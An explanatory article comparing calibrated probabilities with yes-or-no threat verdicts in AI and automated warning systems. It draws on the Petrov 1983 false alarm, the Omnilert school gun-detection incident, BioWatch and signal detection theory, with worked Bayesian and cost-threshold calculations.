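# Calibrated probabilities or yes-or-no threat verdicts: how AI advisers should report uncertainty when a false alarm could be catastrophic

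## What is the difference between a probability and a threat verdict?

Warning systems watch for rare and dangerous events, such as a missile launch, a gun in a school or a patient's heart stopping, and alert the people who have to respond. An alert can be a threat verdict, which is a yes-or-no report of whether the danger is present, or a probability, which is a number for how likely the danger is. More and more of these systems are AI advisers, which are programs, usually trained on past examples, that interpret sensor readings, images or records for a human decision-maker. The form of the report matters most when acting on a false alarm could be a disaster.

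### Two false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, which detected the infrared glow of missile exhaust. A computer at the command center analyzed their data for signs of a launch from American missile fields (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). That night it reported one intercontinental missile and then four more. Petrov remembered a siren and a "big, back-lit, red screen with the word 'launch' on it" (quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77*, 2017). Cold War tensions were high, and less than four weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the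 chain of command.

He called it a false alarm instead. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the reasons Petrov later offered. The main one was that a real American attack would have involved enough missiles to cripple the country, and five were too few. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground-based radar, which was more reliable and would have picked up real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, showed nothing unusual. None of this was in the satellite data. The satellites had actually detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the software classed as five missiles.

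At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the people responsible for checking an alert also got it right, but armed police came anyway. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was waiting with other teenagers for a ride home after football practice and had been eating a bag of Doritos. He was flagged by Omnilert, an AI program the county's schools use to search footage from thousands of security cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the alert was triggered by the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. The object's reflective surface also contributed, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilert?*. Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it to school and police personnel.

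According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police department facilitator had reviewed and canceled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Officers handcuffed the teenagers at gunpoint and found no gun. The principal had opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general warned in a report that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message.

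Four students sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026, according to the *Omnilert Litigation* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. Matthews reports that the suit alleges the software had put the probability of a firearm at 90%.

### A verdict is a score with a cut-off

Both alerts began as a quantity that varies by degree. Infrared light can be faint or strong, and it reaches a satellite mixed with light from other sources. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) quotes a press account in which the Soviet computer weighed the signal against static before it reported a launch. Omnilert's software assesses the likelihood of a threat, and only alerts that reach a set threshold go to the monitoring staff. Similarly, one common type of household smoke alarm measures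 how much light the smoke scatters and sounds when the reading passes a level that the manufacturer chose.

A detector turns the evidence into a score *x*, and its designer picks a cut-off *c*. The verdict is "threat" if *x* ≥ *c* and "no threat" otherwise. Someone who receives only the verdict cannot tell how far the score was from the cut-off.

The evidence does not determine where *c* should be. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more real threat, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a statement quoted in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), Omnilert said it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That rule is sensible if an alert only leads a trained person to look at a picture, but much worse if it brings officers with drawn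 guns. At Kenwood, a cut-off suited to picture review ended up serving both purposes, since the notification went to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department, and the principal could see it too.

A score is also not yet a probability. Many programs output a number between 0 and 1, and a designer can print 0.9 as "90%" without checking how often cases with that score turn out to be real threats. Turning a score into a calibrated probability requires knowing how common the threat is, which makes a very large difference when threats are rare.

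Designers can pass this graded information on to the user in full, in part or hardly at all. Suppose that a camera system puts the probability of a gun at 30%. Five formats are worth telling apart:

- A *verdict* is a yes-or-no report. The screen shows "Gun detected" if 30% is above the cut-off, and nothing if it is below.
- A *graded alarm* has three or more levels of likelihood, such as "possible", "likely" and "near-certain". Here the user might see "Possible gun". Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this a likelihood alarm.
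- A *risk-only display* gives the number, "30% probability of a gun", and leaves the user to decide what to do about it. The medical literature calls such displays assistive.
- A *recommendation display* gives advice, such as "Check the live camera before calling the police". In medicine these displays are called directive.
- A *probability with recommendation* puts the 30% and the advice on the same screen.

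The verdict "a missile is on its way" is a claim about the world, and nobody can get from it to the recommendation "retaliate" without some view of how bad each possible mistake would be. People easily confuse verdicts with recommendations because a siren tends to work as both. Petrov's screen showed the verdict, and the instruction to pass it on came from his orders.

### Hits, misses, calibration and discrimination

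Comparing the formats requires a few terms for how good a detector is, which a small invented example can define. Three detectors examine the same twenty camera images, six of which show a real gun. Guns are far rarer than this on real school cameras, but this proportion keeps the counting easy. The last three columns give the probability of a gun that each detector assigns to each kind of image.

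| Kind of image | Images | Real guns | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, gun-like outline | 5 | 4 | 80% | 30% | 99% |
| Partly hidden object | 5 | 1 | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| Blurred object in a hand | 10 | 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Suppose the designer of Detector A turns its probabilities into verdicts, with a cut-off of 50%. The alarm then sounds for the five clear outlines. Four of these are *hits*, or real threats that set off the alarm, and one is a *false alarm*, or a harmless case that set it off. The two guns among the other images are *misses*. The hit rate is four out of six guns, or 67%, and the false-alarm rate is one out of fourteen harmless images, or 7%. If the designer lowers the cut-off to 15%, the alarm also sounds for the partly hidden objects. This gives five hits, one miss and five false alarms, so the hit rate rises to 83% and the false-alarm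 rate to 36%. Both rates rise because the cut-off has moved, although the detector itself is no better or worse than before.

Kenwood was a false alarm in this sense. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged miss at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. Matthews reports that the complaint alleges the system was running but failed to identify a student's handgun before a fatal shooting. No court has ruled on the claim. If Omnilert moved its cut-off in response to either lawsuit, the other kind of error would become more common.

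*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens. Detector A is calibrated because four in five of the images it puts at 80% show a gun, and its 20% and 10% probabilities match the results too. Detector B is also calibrated, because it gives every image 30% and six of the twenty images, or 30%, show a gun. But Detector B only repeats the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the threat is present, so its user can respond to every image or to none, with no way to tell which ones deserve a second look.

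Detector B lacks *discrimination*, the ability to separate real threats from harmless cases, whatever the exact values of the scores. A standard measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly drawn real threat scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless case, counting ties as half. Statisticians call this the area under the curve, or AUC. It is 83% for Detector A and 50% for Detector B, which is no better than a coin toss.

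Detector C has the opposite fault. Its probabilities are badly wrong. Only one in five of the images it rates at 90% shows a gun. But it ranks the images in the same order as Detector A, so its discrimination is also 83%. With a cut-off at 95%, Detector C would produce the same verdicts as Detector A with a cut-off at 50%.

These faults need different remedies. Someone with a good record of past cases can repair Detector C by relabeling its outputs, so that 99% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 20% and 60% becomes 10%. Relabeling can't help Detector B, because it gives every case the same number. A school district can collect the record needed to repair Detector C, but there are no comparable past cases to collect for a nuclear attack.

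The format also determines which of a detector's faults affect the user. Detector C's poor calibration does no harm if users see only verdicts based on a well-placed cut-off. If they see its probabilities, a principal or a duty officer may act on a "90%" that should be 20%. A detector therefore needs better calibration to display probabilities than to give verdicts, which is a serious argument for verdicts wherever nobody has checked the numbers.

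One false alarm cannot show whether the alleged 90% at Kenwood was a bad probability. If the figure was calibrated, about one in ten such alerts should turn out to be harmless, and this could have been one of them. Checking it would require the outcome of every alert that scored about 90%. The figures reported from the inspector general's investigation do not divide the alerts by score, but they give some grounds for suspicion. According to Matthews, monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged, and of the alerts that then reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. In their lawsuit, the students treat this as a false-positive rate above 99%, which goes too far, because some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, if scores near 90% were common among those alerts, the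 software was heavily overconfident.

### An ideal user and a real one

The difference between a probability and a verdict matters only because detectors make mistakes. A perfect detector would give 100% to every real threat and 0% to everything else, so its probabilities would carry the same information as its verdicts. With an imperfect detector, choosing between the two formats means choosing how to handle its errors.

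In 1983, the software that mistook sunlight for five missiles could have assigned a high probability to the same mistake, and a high number might have been harder for Petrov to dismiss than a word, though a modest percentage might have made his decision easier. At Kenwood, if the complaint is accurate, the software did produce a high number. The Banner's account of what the principal did mentions a text message, a video and an enlarged image, but no percentage. The armed response followed because the principal did not see the cancellation in time, and reporting a probability instead of a verdict would not have fixed that.

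The better format for an ideal user may not be the better one for real users. An ideal user knows how bad a miss and a false alarm would each be, combines the report correctly with everything else they know, and never gets tired or rushed. They can turn a calibrated probability into a verdict by applying their own cut-off, but they can't recover the probability from a verdict. This gives probabilities an initial advantage, and mathematics can determine how much it is worth. Experiments and field records are needed to find out which format is better for real users, such as an officer on a night shift with minutes to decide or a school principal reading the report on a phone.

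## How certain must a warning be before anyone acts on it?

An ideal user who receives an alarm needs to know how probable the threat now is and whether that justifies a response. If the threat is rare and a mistaken response would be a disaster, a single alarm, even from a very accurate detector, leaves the probability far too low to justify one.

### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4.

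Every alarm comes either from a real threat or from a harmless case. The share of all cases that are real threats and set off the alarm is the base rate times the hit rate. The share that are harmless and set it off anyway is one minus the base rate, times the false-alarm rate. Dividing the real alarms by the false ones gives the odds that an alarm is real:

odds after the alarm = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [hit rate / false-alarm rate]

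The left-hand bracket is the odds before the alarm. The right-hand bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more likely the alarm is if the threat is real than if it is not. The same rule works for any other evidence, such as a radar reading or an intelligence report, once somebody has estimated its likelihood ratio.

Suppose a sensor watches for a missile attack, and the chance of an attack during any one watch is 1 in 100,000. The sensor sounds an alarm in 99% of watches with an attack and 0.1% of watches without one. These numbers are invented, but they describe a very good sensor. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. The odds of an attack were 1 to 99,999 before the alarm, so afterward they are 990 to 99,999, which is a probability of about 1%.

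Counting cases gives the same answer. Ten million watches would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. It would also give false alarms on 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 watches, or about 10,000 times. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms would be real. This share is the alarm's *positive predictive value*, and it can be tiny even if the hit rate is close to perfect. An alarm raises the chance of an attack almost a thousandfold, but only to about 1%.

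### Sensors that share a mistake

One remedy is to check a second sensor. If it has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, its alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again. This raises them from about 1:101 to almost 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that a false alarm from one sensor doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Suppose instead that the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, because the same thing sometimes sets off both. After a false alarm from the first sensor, the chance of one from the second is then 10% instead of 0.1%. This reduces the second alarm's likelihood ratio to 0.99 / 0.1, or 9.9, and the probability of an attack after both alarms is about 9%, compared with 91% if the sensors were independent.

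More sensors with the same weakness would not help. In this example, both sensors sound falsely in one watch out of 10,000, ten times as often as attacks occur. If the shared cause would fool every added sensor too, even a hundred unanimous alarms could not raise the probability of an attack above about 9%.

The five missiles Oko reported in 1983 were an extreme case. All five reports came from the same sunlight on the same clouds, so they were little more evidence of an attack than one would have been. Petrov had better reason to rely on ground-based radar, which doesn't detect missiles by the glow of their exhaust and so would not have mistaken sunlight for a launch. An independent sensor also provides evidence when it detects nothing. In the invented example, silence from a second sensor has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.999, or about 1 to 100, and would cut the probability of an attack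 from 1% to 1 in 10,000. This applies only if the missiles would have been within the sensor's view by then. Before that, an empty radar screen is no evidence either way.

### The action threshold

Whether a probability of 1%, 9% or 91% is enough to justify acting depends on the action. Let C(false alarm) be the extra loss from acting when there is no threat, compared with doing nothing. Let C(miss) be the extra loss from doing nothing when the threat is real, compared with acting. Because each loss is measured against the right action, neither includes damage that an attack would do regardless of the decision.

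If the probability of a threat is *p*, acting has an expected extra loss of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and doing nothing has an expected extra loss of *p* × C(miss). Acting is better if *p* × C(miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). Solving for *p* gives the *action threshold*:

p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. If a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and if a false alarm is a thousand times worse than a miss, it rises to about 99.9%. The threshold depends only on how bad the mistakes are relative to each other, so nobody has to estimate the total harm of a war to use the formula. In odds, the rule is simply to act once the odds of a threat exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

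A ratio of 1,000 to 1 might be appropriate for a nuclear strike, because launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, while a government that waits through a real attack may still be able to respond with its surviving forces. The ratio is invented, and someone who expected no forces to survive would choose a lower one. At 1,000 to 1, two independent alarms are not enough, since they leave a 9% chance that there is no attack. Three would be enough, since they raise the probability of an attack to about 99.99%. But if the sensors share the weakness described above, no number of alarms can justify a strike.

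Deciding how bad each kind of error would be is harder than using the formula, even for everyday decisions with plenty of data. Blood thinners can prevent dangerous clots in hospital patients, but they also increase bleeding. In *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to find the probability of a clot above which a patient should get the drug. A calculation based only on patients' health put the threshold at 0.3%, and one that also counted money put it at 1%. In a survey of 214 doctors, the median threshold for high risk was 5%. Prescriptions in the same hospitals implied a threshold of 0.55%, but the doctors were probably influenced by their software, which labeled patients as high-risk from 0.75%.

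Among 41,036 patients, the 0.3% threshold would make about 75% eligible for the drug, while the doctors' stated threshold would make fewer than 0.5% eligible. The survey also asked about the threshold in another way, by asking how many patients a doctor would treat to prevent one clot. A doctor's answer to one question did not predict their answer to the other. If doctors' stated thresholds are this unreliable for a routine prescription, an official's stated threshold for a military response deserves even less confidence.

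### The best place for a verdict's cut-off

The calculations so far treated each sensor's cut-off as given. Finding the best cut-off requires a model of the scores behind the verdict, and *signal detection theory* provides one. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with someone judging from a scowl whether another person is angry. Some people scowl when they are concentrating, so the scowls of angry and calm people overlap in intensity, and any cut-off will misjudge some people.

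In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of harmless cases form a bell curve centered on 0, and the scores of real threats form one of the same width further to the right. The distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve), is called *d′*, pronounced "d-prime". A larger d′ means the curves overlap less and discrimination is better. The cut-off, called the *criterion* in this literature, is a vertical line through both curves. The hit rate is the share of the threat curve to the right of this line, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve to the right of it.

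Moving the criterion from far right to far left raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Plotting the first against the second gives the *ROC curve*, short for "receiver operating characteristic". It runs from the bottom left corner, where the alarm never sounds, to the top right, where it always does. A detector with no discrimination gives a straight diagonal, and better detectors give curves that bulge further toward the top left. The area under the curve is the AUC from the twenty-image example, and it is 99.8% for a detector with a d′ of 4.

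The d′ determines which curve a detector has, while the base rate and the costs determine the best point on it. Acting is worthwhile if the odds of a threat, after the evidence, exceed C(false alarm) / C(miss). By Bayes' rule, those odds are the odds before the evidence times its likelihood ratio. Rearranging gives the smallest likelihood ratio that justifies action, which signal detection theorists call β:

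β = ((1 − p) / p) × (C(false alarm) / C(miss))

Here *p* is the base rate of attacks. If an attack occurs in 1 of 100,000 watches and a false alarm is 1,000 times as bad as a miss, β is 99,999 × 1,000, or about 100 million. To justify an alarm, the evidence must be about 100 million times as probable during an attack as without one.

A detector with a d′ of 4 rarely produces evidence that strong. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio of a score *x* is e raised to the power (d′*x* − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for *x* gives the best cut-off:

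x = (ln β / d′) + (d′ / 2)

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology article, gives the same rule but measures the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, which divided by 4 gives 4.61. Adding the midpoint, 2, puts the cut-off at 6.61. Real attacks score 4 on average, so the cut-off is 2.61 standard deviations above a typical attack. On a bell curve, about 0.5% of real attacks would score that high.

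The best possible verdict system for this decision would therefore call for action in only about 0.5% of real attacks, because a more sensitive one would do more expected harm through false alarms than it prevented. A better detector helps, but not enough. The sensor in the earlier example, with a hit rate of 99%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a d′ of about 5.4, would call for action in 24% of attacks if its cut-off were moved to the best place for this decision.

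These figures depend on the invented costs and the shape of the curves. At a cut-off of 6.61, the bell curve for harmless cases predicts one false alarm in about 50 billion watches. Real errors are unlikely to follow a bell curve. Sunlight reflected from clouds rarely reaches a satellite, but when it does, it can look very much like a missile, and such cases produce far more extreme scores than a bell curve allows for. It is also unclear whether anyone could verify probabilities this small.

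### Separate thresholds for separate actions

Warnings are still useful, because a government can respond to one without launching a strike. It can check other sensors, put crews on alert, or disperse its aircraft so that an attack could not destroy them all on the ground. These actions have different consequences, so each has its own threshold. The following table applies the formulas above to four actions, using the same base rate and a d′ of 4. All the cost ratios are invented.

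| Action | Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Action threshold | Share of real attacks that would trigger it | Chance of a false alarm per watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check other sensors | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 92% | 1 in 200 |
| Put crews on alert | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Disperse aircraft | 1 to 1 | 50% | 19% | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Strike | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.5% | 1 in 50 billion |

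Checking takes only a little staff time if there is no attack, so it is worthwhile even at a 0.01% chance of one. Dispersing aircraft has a much higher threshold here because an adversary might take it for preparation to attack. With these ratios, none of the alarms would justify a strike. The single alarm that left a 1% chance of an attack is more than enough reason to check and to alert crews. Two independent alarms, at 91%, would also justify dispersing aircraft, but two with a shared weakness, at 9%, would not.

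Low-risk actions, such as checking a warning, also inform decisions about drastic ones, such as a strike. Checking produces new evidence, and each independent piece multiplies the odds again, so a probability of 1% can become 91% or 1 in 10,000 within minutes. Even a sensor that could hardly ever justify a strike by itself can therefore prompt checks that help a government find out what is happening.

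A person can be one of the checks. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* shows that after an automated aid raises an alarm, a person with their own evidence should replace the base rate in the formula for β with the updated probability. In the example, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β falls from about 100,000 to about 100. A duty officer checking the raw data can therefore act on much weaker signs after an alarm than without one. This assumes that the officer's errors are independent of the sensor's, but an officer who examines the same satellite image may be misled by the same reflection.

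### Computer security and the cost of a miss

In computer security, by contrast, a missed attack is usually worse than a false alarm. Large organizations employ analysts to decide which automated alerts about their networks to investigate. An unnecessary investigation wastes some of an analyst's time, whereas a missed attack can lead to the loss of the organization's data. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the action-threshold formula to this work, treating a missed attack as ten times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%.

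Chowdhury and Tanvir tested several rules on a standard set of network records. One rule investigated alerts only if the software's uncorrected score was at least 70%, to imitate analysts who act only on high scores. It missed more attacks than the 9% threshold applied to calibrated probabilities, and the total cost of its errors was much higher. The simulation is evidence that a badly chosen threshold can greatly increase the cost of errors, but no analysts took part, so it isn't evidence of how they actually use the scores.

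The rarity of real threats remains a problem even when the threshold for acting is low. The best-known argument about this is in computer scientist Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Only 20 of the million records then come from an intruder.

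Suppose a detector catches every intrusion record and falsely flags just 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, about 66% of its alarms are real. If its hit rate drops to 70%, this figure falls only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms are real, even with a perfect hit rate. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions.

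He then compared this standard with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Others came close, including one that searched for the signatures of known attacks. But the largest test used simulated network traffic, and its detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them. Axelsson also had to assume the number of intrusions, because hardly any real figures were available. He expected the false-alarm problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more log records without attracting proportionally more intruders.

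The argument is weakest where it moves from these percentages to what people will do. Axelsson set his standard at a point where about half the alarms were real. He thought that most operators would distrust even that detector, and that nobody would care about an alarm if only 2% were real. He based this on studies of people who run power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had done such experiments in computer security.

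An ideal user would decide which alarms to investigate by weighing the harm of a missed intrusion against the effort of a wasted investigation. If a miss is ten times as bad, alarms that are real 58% of the time are well worth investigating, but alarms that are real 2% of the time are not. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%, so even the 2% alarms are worth investigating. Axelsson is pessimistic because people have limited attention. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, his imaginary installation would produce about a hundred false alarms a day for a single security officer who probably has other duties.

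*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma: acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The table of separate actions suggests resolving this by giving most alarms a quick, cheap check and fully investigating only those it doesn't rule out.

### BioWatch and 149 alarms without an attack

Since 2003, the United States has operated BioWatch, a warning system for a very rare kind of attack, the release of dangerous germs into a city's air. About 600 collectors draw air through filters, and laboratories test the filters, in most places once a day, for genetic material from five kinds of germ. If a screening test is positive, the laboratory runs several more tests for other parts of the same germ's DNA. If these are also positive, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result".

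According to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, laboratories declared 149 of these results from 2003 through 2014. None was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. If all 600 collectors had produced a sample every day for those twelve years, about one in every 18,000 of the roughly 2.6 million samples would have been a false alarm. This is a rough estimate because the network was smaller at first, but it suggests a false-alarm rate well below the 0.1% of the invented missile sensor. Every alarm was still false because there were no attacks to detect.

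Most of the 149 detections came from tests for *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia, and officials attributed them to a harmless relative that lives naturally in the environment. Experts told GAO that scientists had no reason before BioWatch to find out how common such relatives were. In those years, the laboratories got both their screening tests and their confirming tests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The confirming tests seemed to provide independent evidence, but the relative's DNA could pass all of them as well as the screening test.

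The program changed its tests in 2011 and 2012. It adopted a stricter cut-off for calling a sample positive, which reduces false alarms but can also make a test less sensitive. For screening, it switched to Department of Defense tests that detect different stretches of DNA, and in December 2012 it added tests that can distinguish the dangerous *Francisella* from its harmless relatives. Detections fell from 23 in 2010 to 14 in 2011 and 5 in 2012, with none in 2013 or 2014. GAO did not analyze how much of this drop was due to the new tests, and the yearly numbers had varied a lot before. But the timing suggests that using tests with more independent errors contributed to the drop.

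The Department of Homeland Security had claimed that BioWatch, which it runs, never produced a false alarm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BioWatch’s chief aim is off-target, U.S. security officials say* (2013). Scientists at the CDC and an expert panel of the National Academy of Sciences disagreed. Part of the difficulty is that a detection can be taken to mean either that a germ is present or that an attack has occurred. A test may correctly find the DNA of a germ that occurs naturally in the area, but if officials treat the result as a warning of an attack, it is still a false alarm.

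In practice, officials used different thresholds for different actions. After each BioWatch detection, a local committee of health officials and emergency responders has to assess whether there is a danger to the public and decide what to do, in consultation with federal officials. In 2005, a false alarm in Washington led officials to consider closing the National Mall. But *The biodefender that cries wolf* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reported that by mid-2012 state and local health officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicines because of a detection. The article took this as proof that they had no confidence in BioWatch. An ideal user of a detector with the same record would have done the same, though the officials may well have had no confidence in it. A positive filter was enough reason to hold a conference call and look for other evidence, such as sick patients,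 but not nearly enough to evacuate a city.

Nobody knows what share of real attacks BioWatch would catch. Officials can't release live germs in a city to test it, and GAO found that the department lacked reliable information about what the system could detect. Without a hit rate, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of an alarm, so a committee that receives an alarm has no sound way to put a probability on an attack.

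In 2019, the department began work on a replacement that was to use machine learning, software that learns from past data, to tell a possible attack from the ordinary contents of city air. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can all produce signals like those of a dangerous germ. Program officials hoped the software would reduce the resulting false alarms, but nobody had used such software for this purpose in a civilian city, and GAO considered it too early to say whether it would work. Defense Daily reported that a commission on biodefense expected about one false alarm per location per day. At 600 locations, that would be about 600 a day, more than BioWatch had in its first twelve years.

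Even this number might be acceptable if, as planned, each alarm only triggered a quick on-site test and first responders acted on the result, but it would be intolerable if each alarm emptied a subway station. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reported that the department later paused the project to reassess it. The original BioWatch was still operating in more than 30 metropolitan areas in July 2026, according to FEMA's funding notice, *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program*.

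## What does a yes-or-no verdict lose, and what does it gain?

An ideal user never benefits from getting a verdict instead of a probability, because the verdict leaves out detail. A duty officer who sees "1%" can compare it with the threshold for each possible action, but one who sees only "attack" has to estimate the probability from the sensor's overall record.

### Blackwell's theorem

This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951. One report is a *garbling* of another if somebody could produce it from the other without any more information about the world, perhaps by adding random errors. A verdict is a garbling of the probability behind it. Blackwell proved that a report is at least as useful as any garbling of it to every ideal user, whatever the base rate and however bad each mistake would be. This is because a user who has the probability can always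 produce the verdict and act on that.

If neither of two reports is a garbling of the other, some decisions go better with the first and others with the second. Probabilities are therefore guaranteed an advantage over verdicts only when both come from the same detector. In the twenty-image example, Detector B's calibrated 30% for every image was much less useful than Detector A's bare verdicts.

Detector A also shows how a verdict can do harm. With a cut-off of 50%, its alarm sounds only for the five clear outlines. Two of the other fifteen images show a gun, so when the alarm doesn't sound, there is still a 13% chance of one. Suppose a school thinks a miss is six times as bad as a false alarm, so it should act when the chance of a gun is above 1/7, or about 14%. With the verdict alone, it ignores all fifteen images that don't set off the alarm. With the probabilities, it also responds to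 the partly hidden objects, which Detector A put at 20%. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 6, the school's mistakes add up to 13 with the verdict and 11 with the probabilities. A school that considers the two mistakes equally bad does equally well with either.

### One forecast, many thresholds

Meteorologists have studied this problem with the *cost-loss model*. A road authority can grit the roads at a cost *C*. If it does nothing and ice forms, it suffers a loss *L*. If the probability of ice is *p*, doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, so gritting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. This ratio is the same action threshold as before, because a false alarm wastes *C* and a miss costs an extra *L* − *C*.

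Different users have different thresholds. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists estimates of *C*/*L* from earlier research: 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for loading fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads. No single cut-off suits them all. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1977 that calibrated probabilities avoid this problem because each user can apply their own threshold.

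Richardson measured how much this matters for real forecasts of rain five days ahead. He defined a forecast's value as its savings over knowing only how often it rains, as a share of the savings a perfect forecast would deliver. A yes-or-no forecast from a single run of the weather model had a value of up to 40% for users with a *C*/*L* of about 30%, but none for those below 20% or above 60%. Probabilities from an ensemble, many runs with slightly different starting conditions, were more valuable to all users.

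This comparison favors probabilities, because many runs contain more information than one. But Richardson also changed only the format, by turning the ensemble's own probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts with cut-offs of 20%, 50% and 80%. Each cut-off worked well for some users and badly for others. ECMWF, the weather center that produced these forecasts, has since reported that its ensemble is worth more than its high-resolution single forecast at every cost-loss ratio.

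In general, a verdict can help an ideal user with no other evidence only if their threshold for acting lies between the probability of a threat after silence and the probability after an alarm. Otherwise they would do the same thing either way. For the missile sensor described earlier, this range runs from about 1 in 10 million to 1%. It includes the thresholds for checking other sensors and alerting crews, but not those for dispersing aircraft or launching a strike.

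A calibrated probability from the same sensor could sometimes justify even a strike. If the bell-curve model held in such extreme cases, about 24% of attacks would produce a high enough score.

A verdict loses nothing if the user has one decision to make, the cut-off is at the right threshold for that decision, and the user has no evidence of their own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) note in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a simple threshold is optimal for anyone who relies only on an AI's calibrated confidence. A smoke alarm comes close to meeting these conditions when everyone in the house is asleep, but not when someone is awake and can see that the smoke is coming from burning toast.

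### Adding a person's own evidence

People who supervise a warning system usually have evidence of their own, and they can lose surprisingly little by getting a yes-or-no verdict instead of a probability. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes several models of how a person could combine their own judgment with an automated aid's. Suppose the person and the aid each have a d′ of 2 and make independent errors, half of all cases are threats, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

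| What the person gets from the aid | Correct decisions | d′ of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 2.00 |
| A verdict | 90% | 2.60 |
| Its full evidence | 92% | 2.83 |

Without the aid, the person's best cut-off is midway between the centers of the two bell curves, one standard deviation from each, so 84% of each curve is on the correct side.

The aid's verdicts are also right 84% of the time, so an alarm raises the odds of a threat from 1:1 to about 5:1. The person should lower their own cut-off by 0.83 standard deviations after an alarm, and raise it by the same amount if there is no alarm. Someone who makes these adjustments is right 90% of the time.

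With the aid's full evidence, the person can add the two scores together. The d′ of the pair is then the square root of the sum of the squares, √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. (The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley's article misprints this formula without the squares.)

In 1,000 cases, the person would make 159 mistakes alone, 97 with the verdicts and 79 with the full evidence. The verdicts therefore provide more than three-quarters of the improvement that the full evidence would. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy's later claim that ignoring uncertainty in forecasts "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value". That claim is too strong for a case like this one, where threats are common and the cut-off is in the right place.

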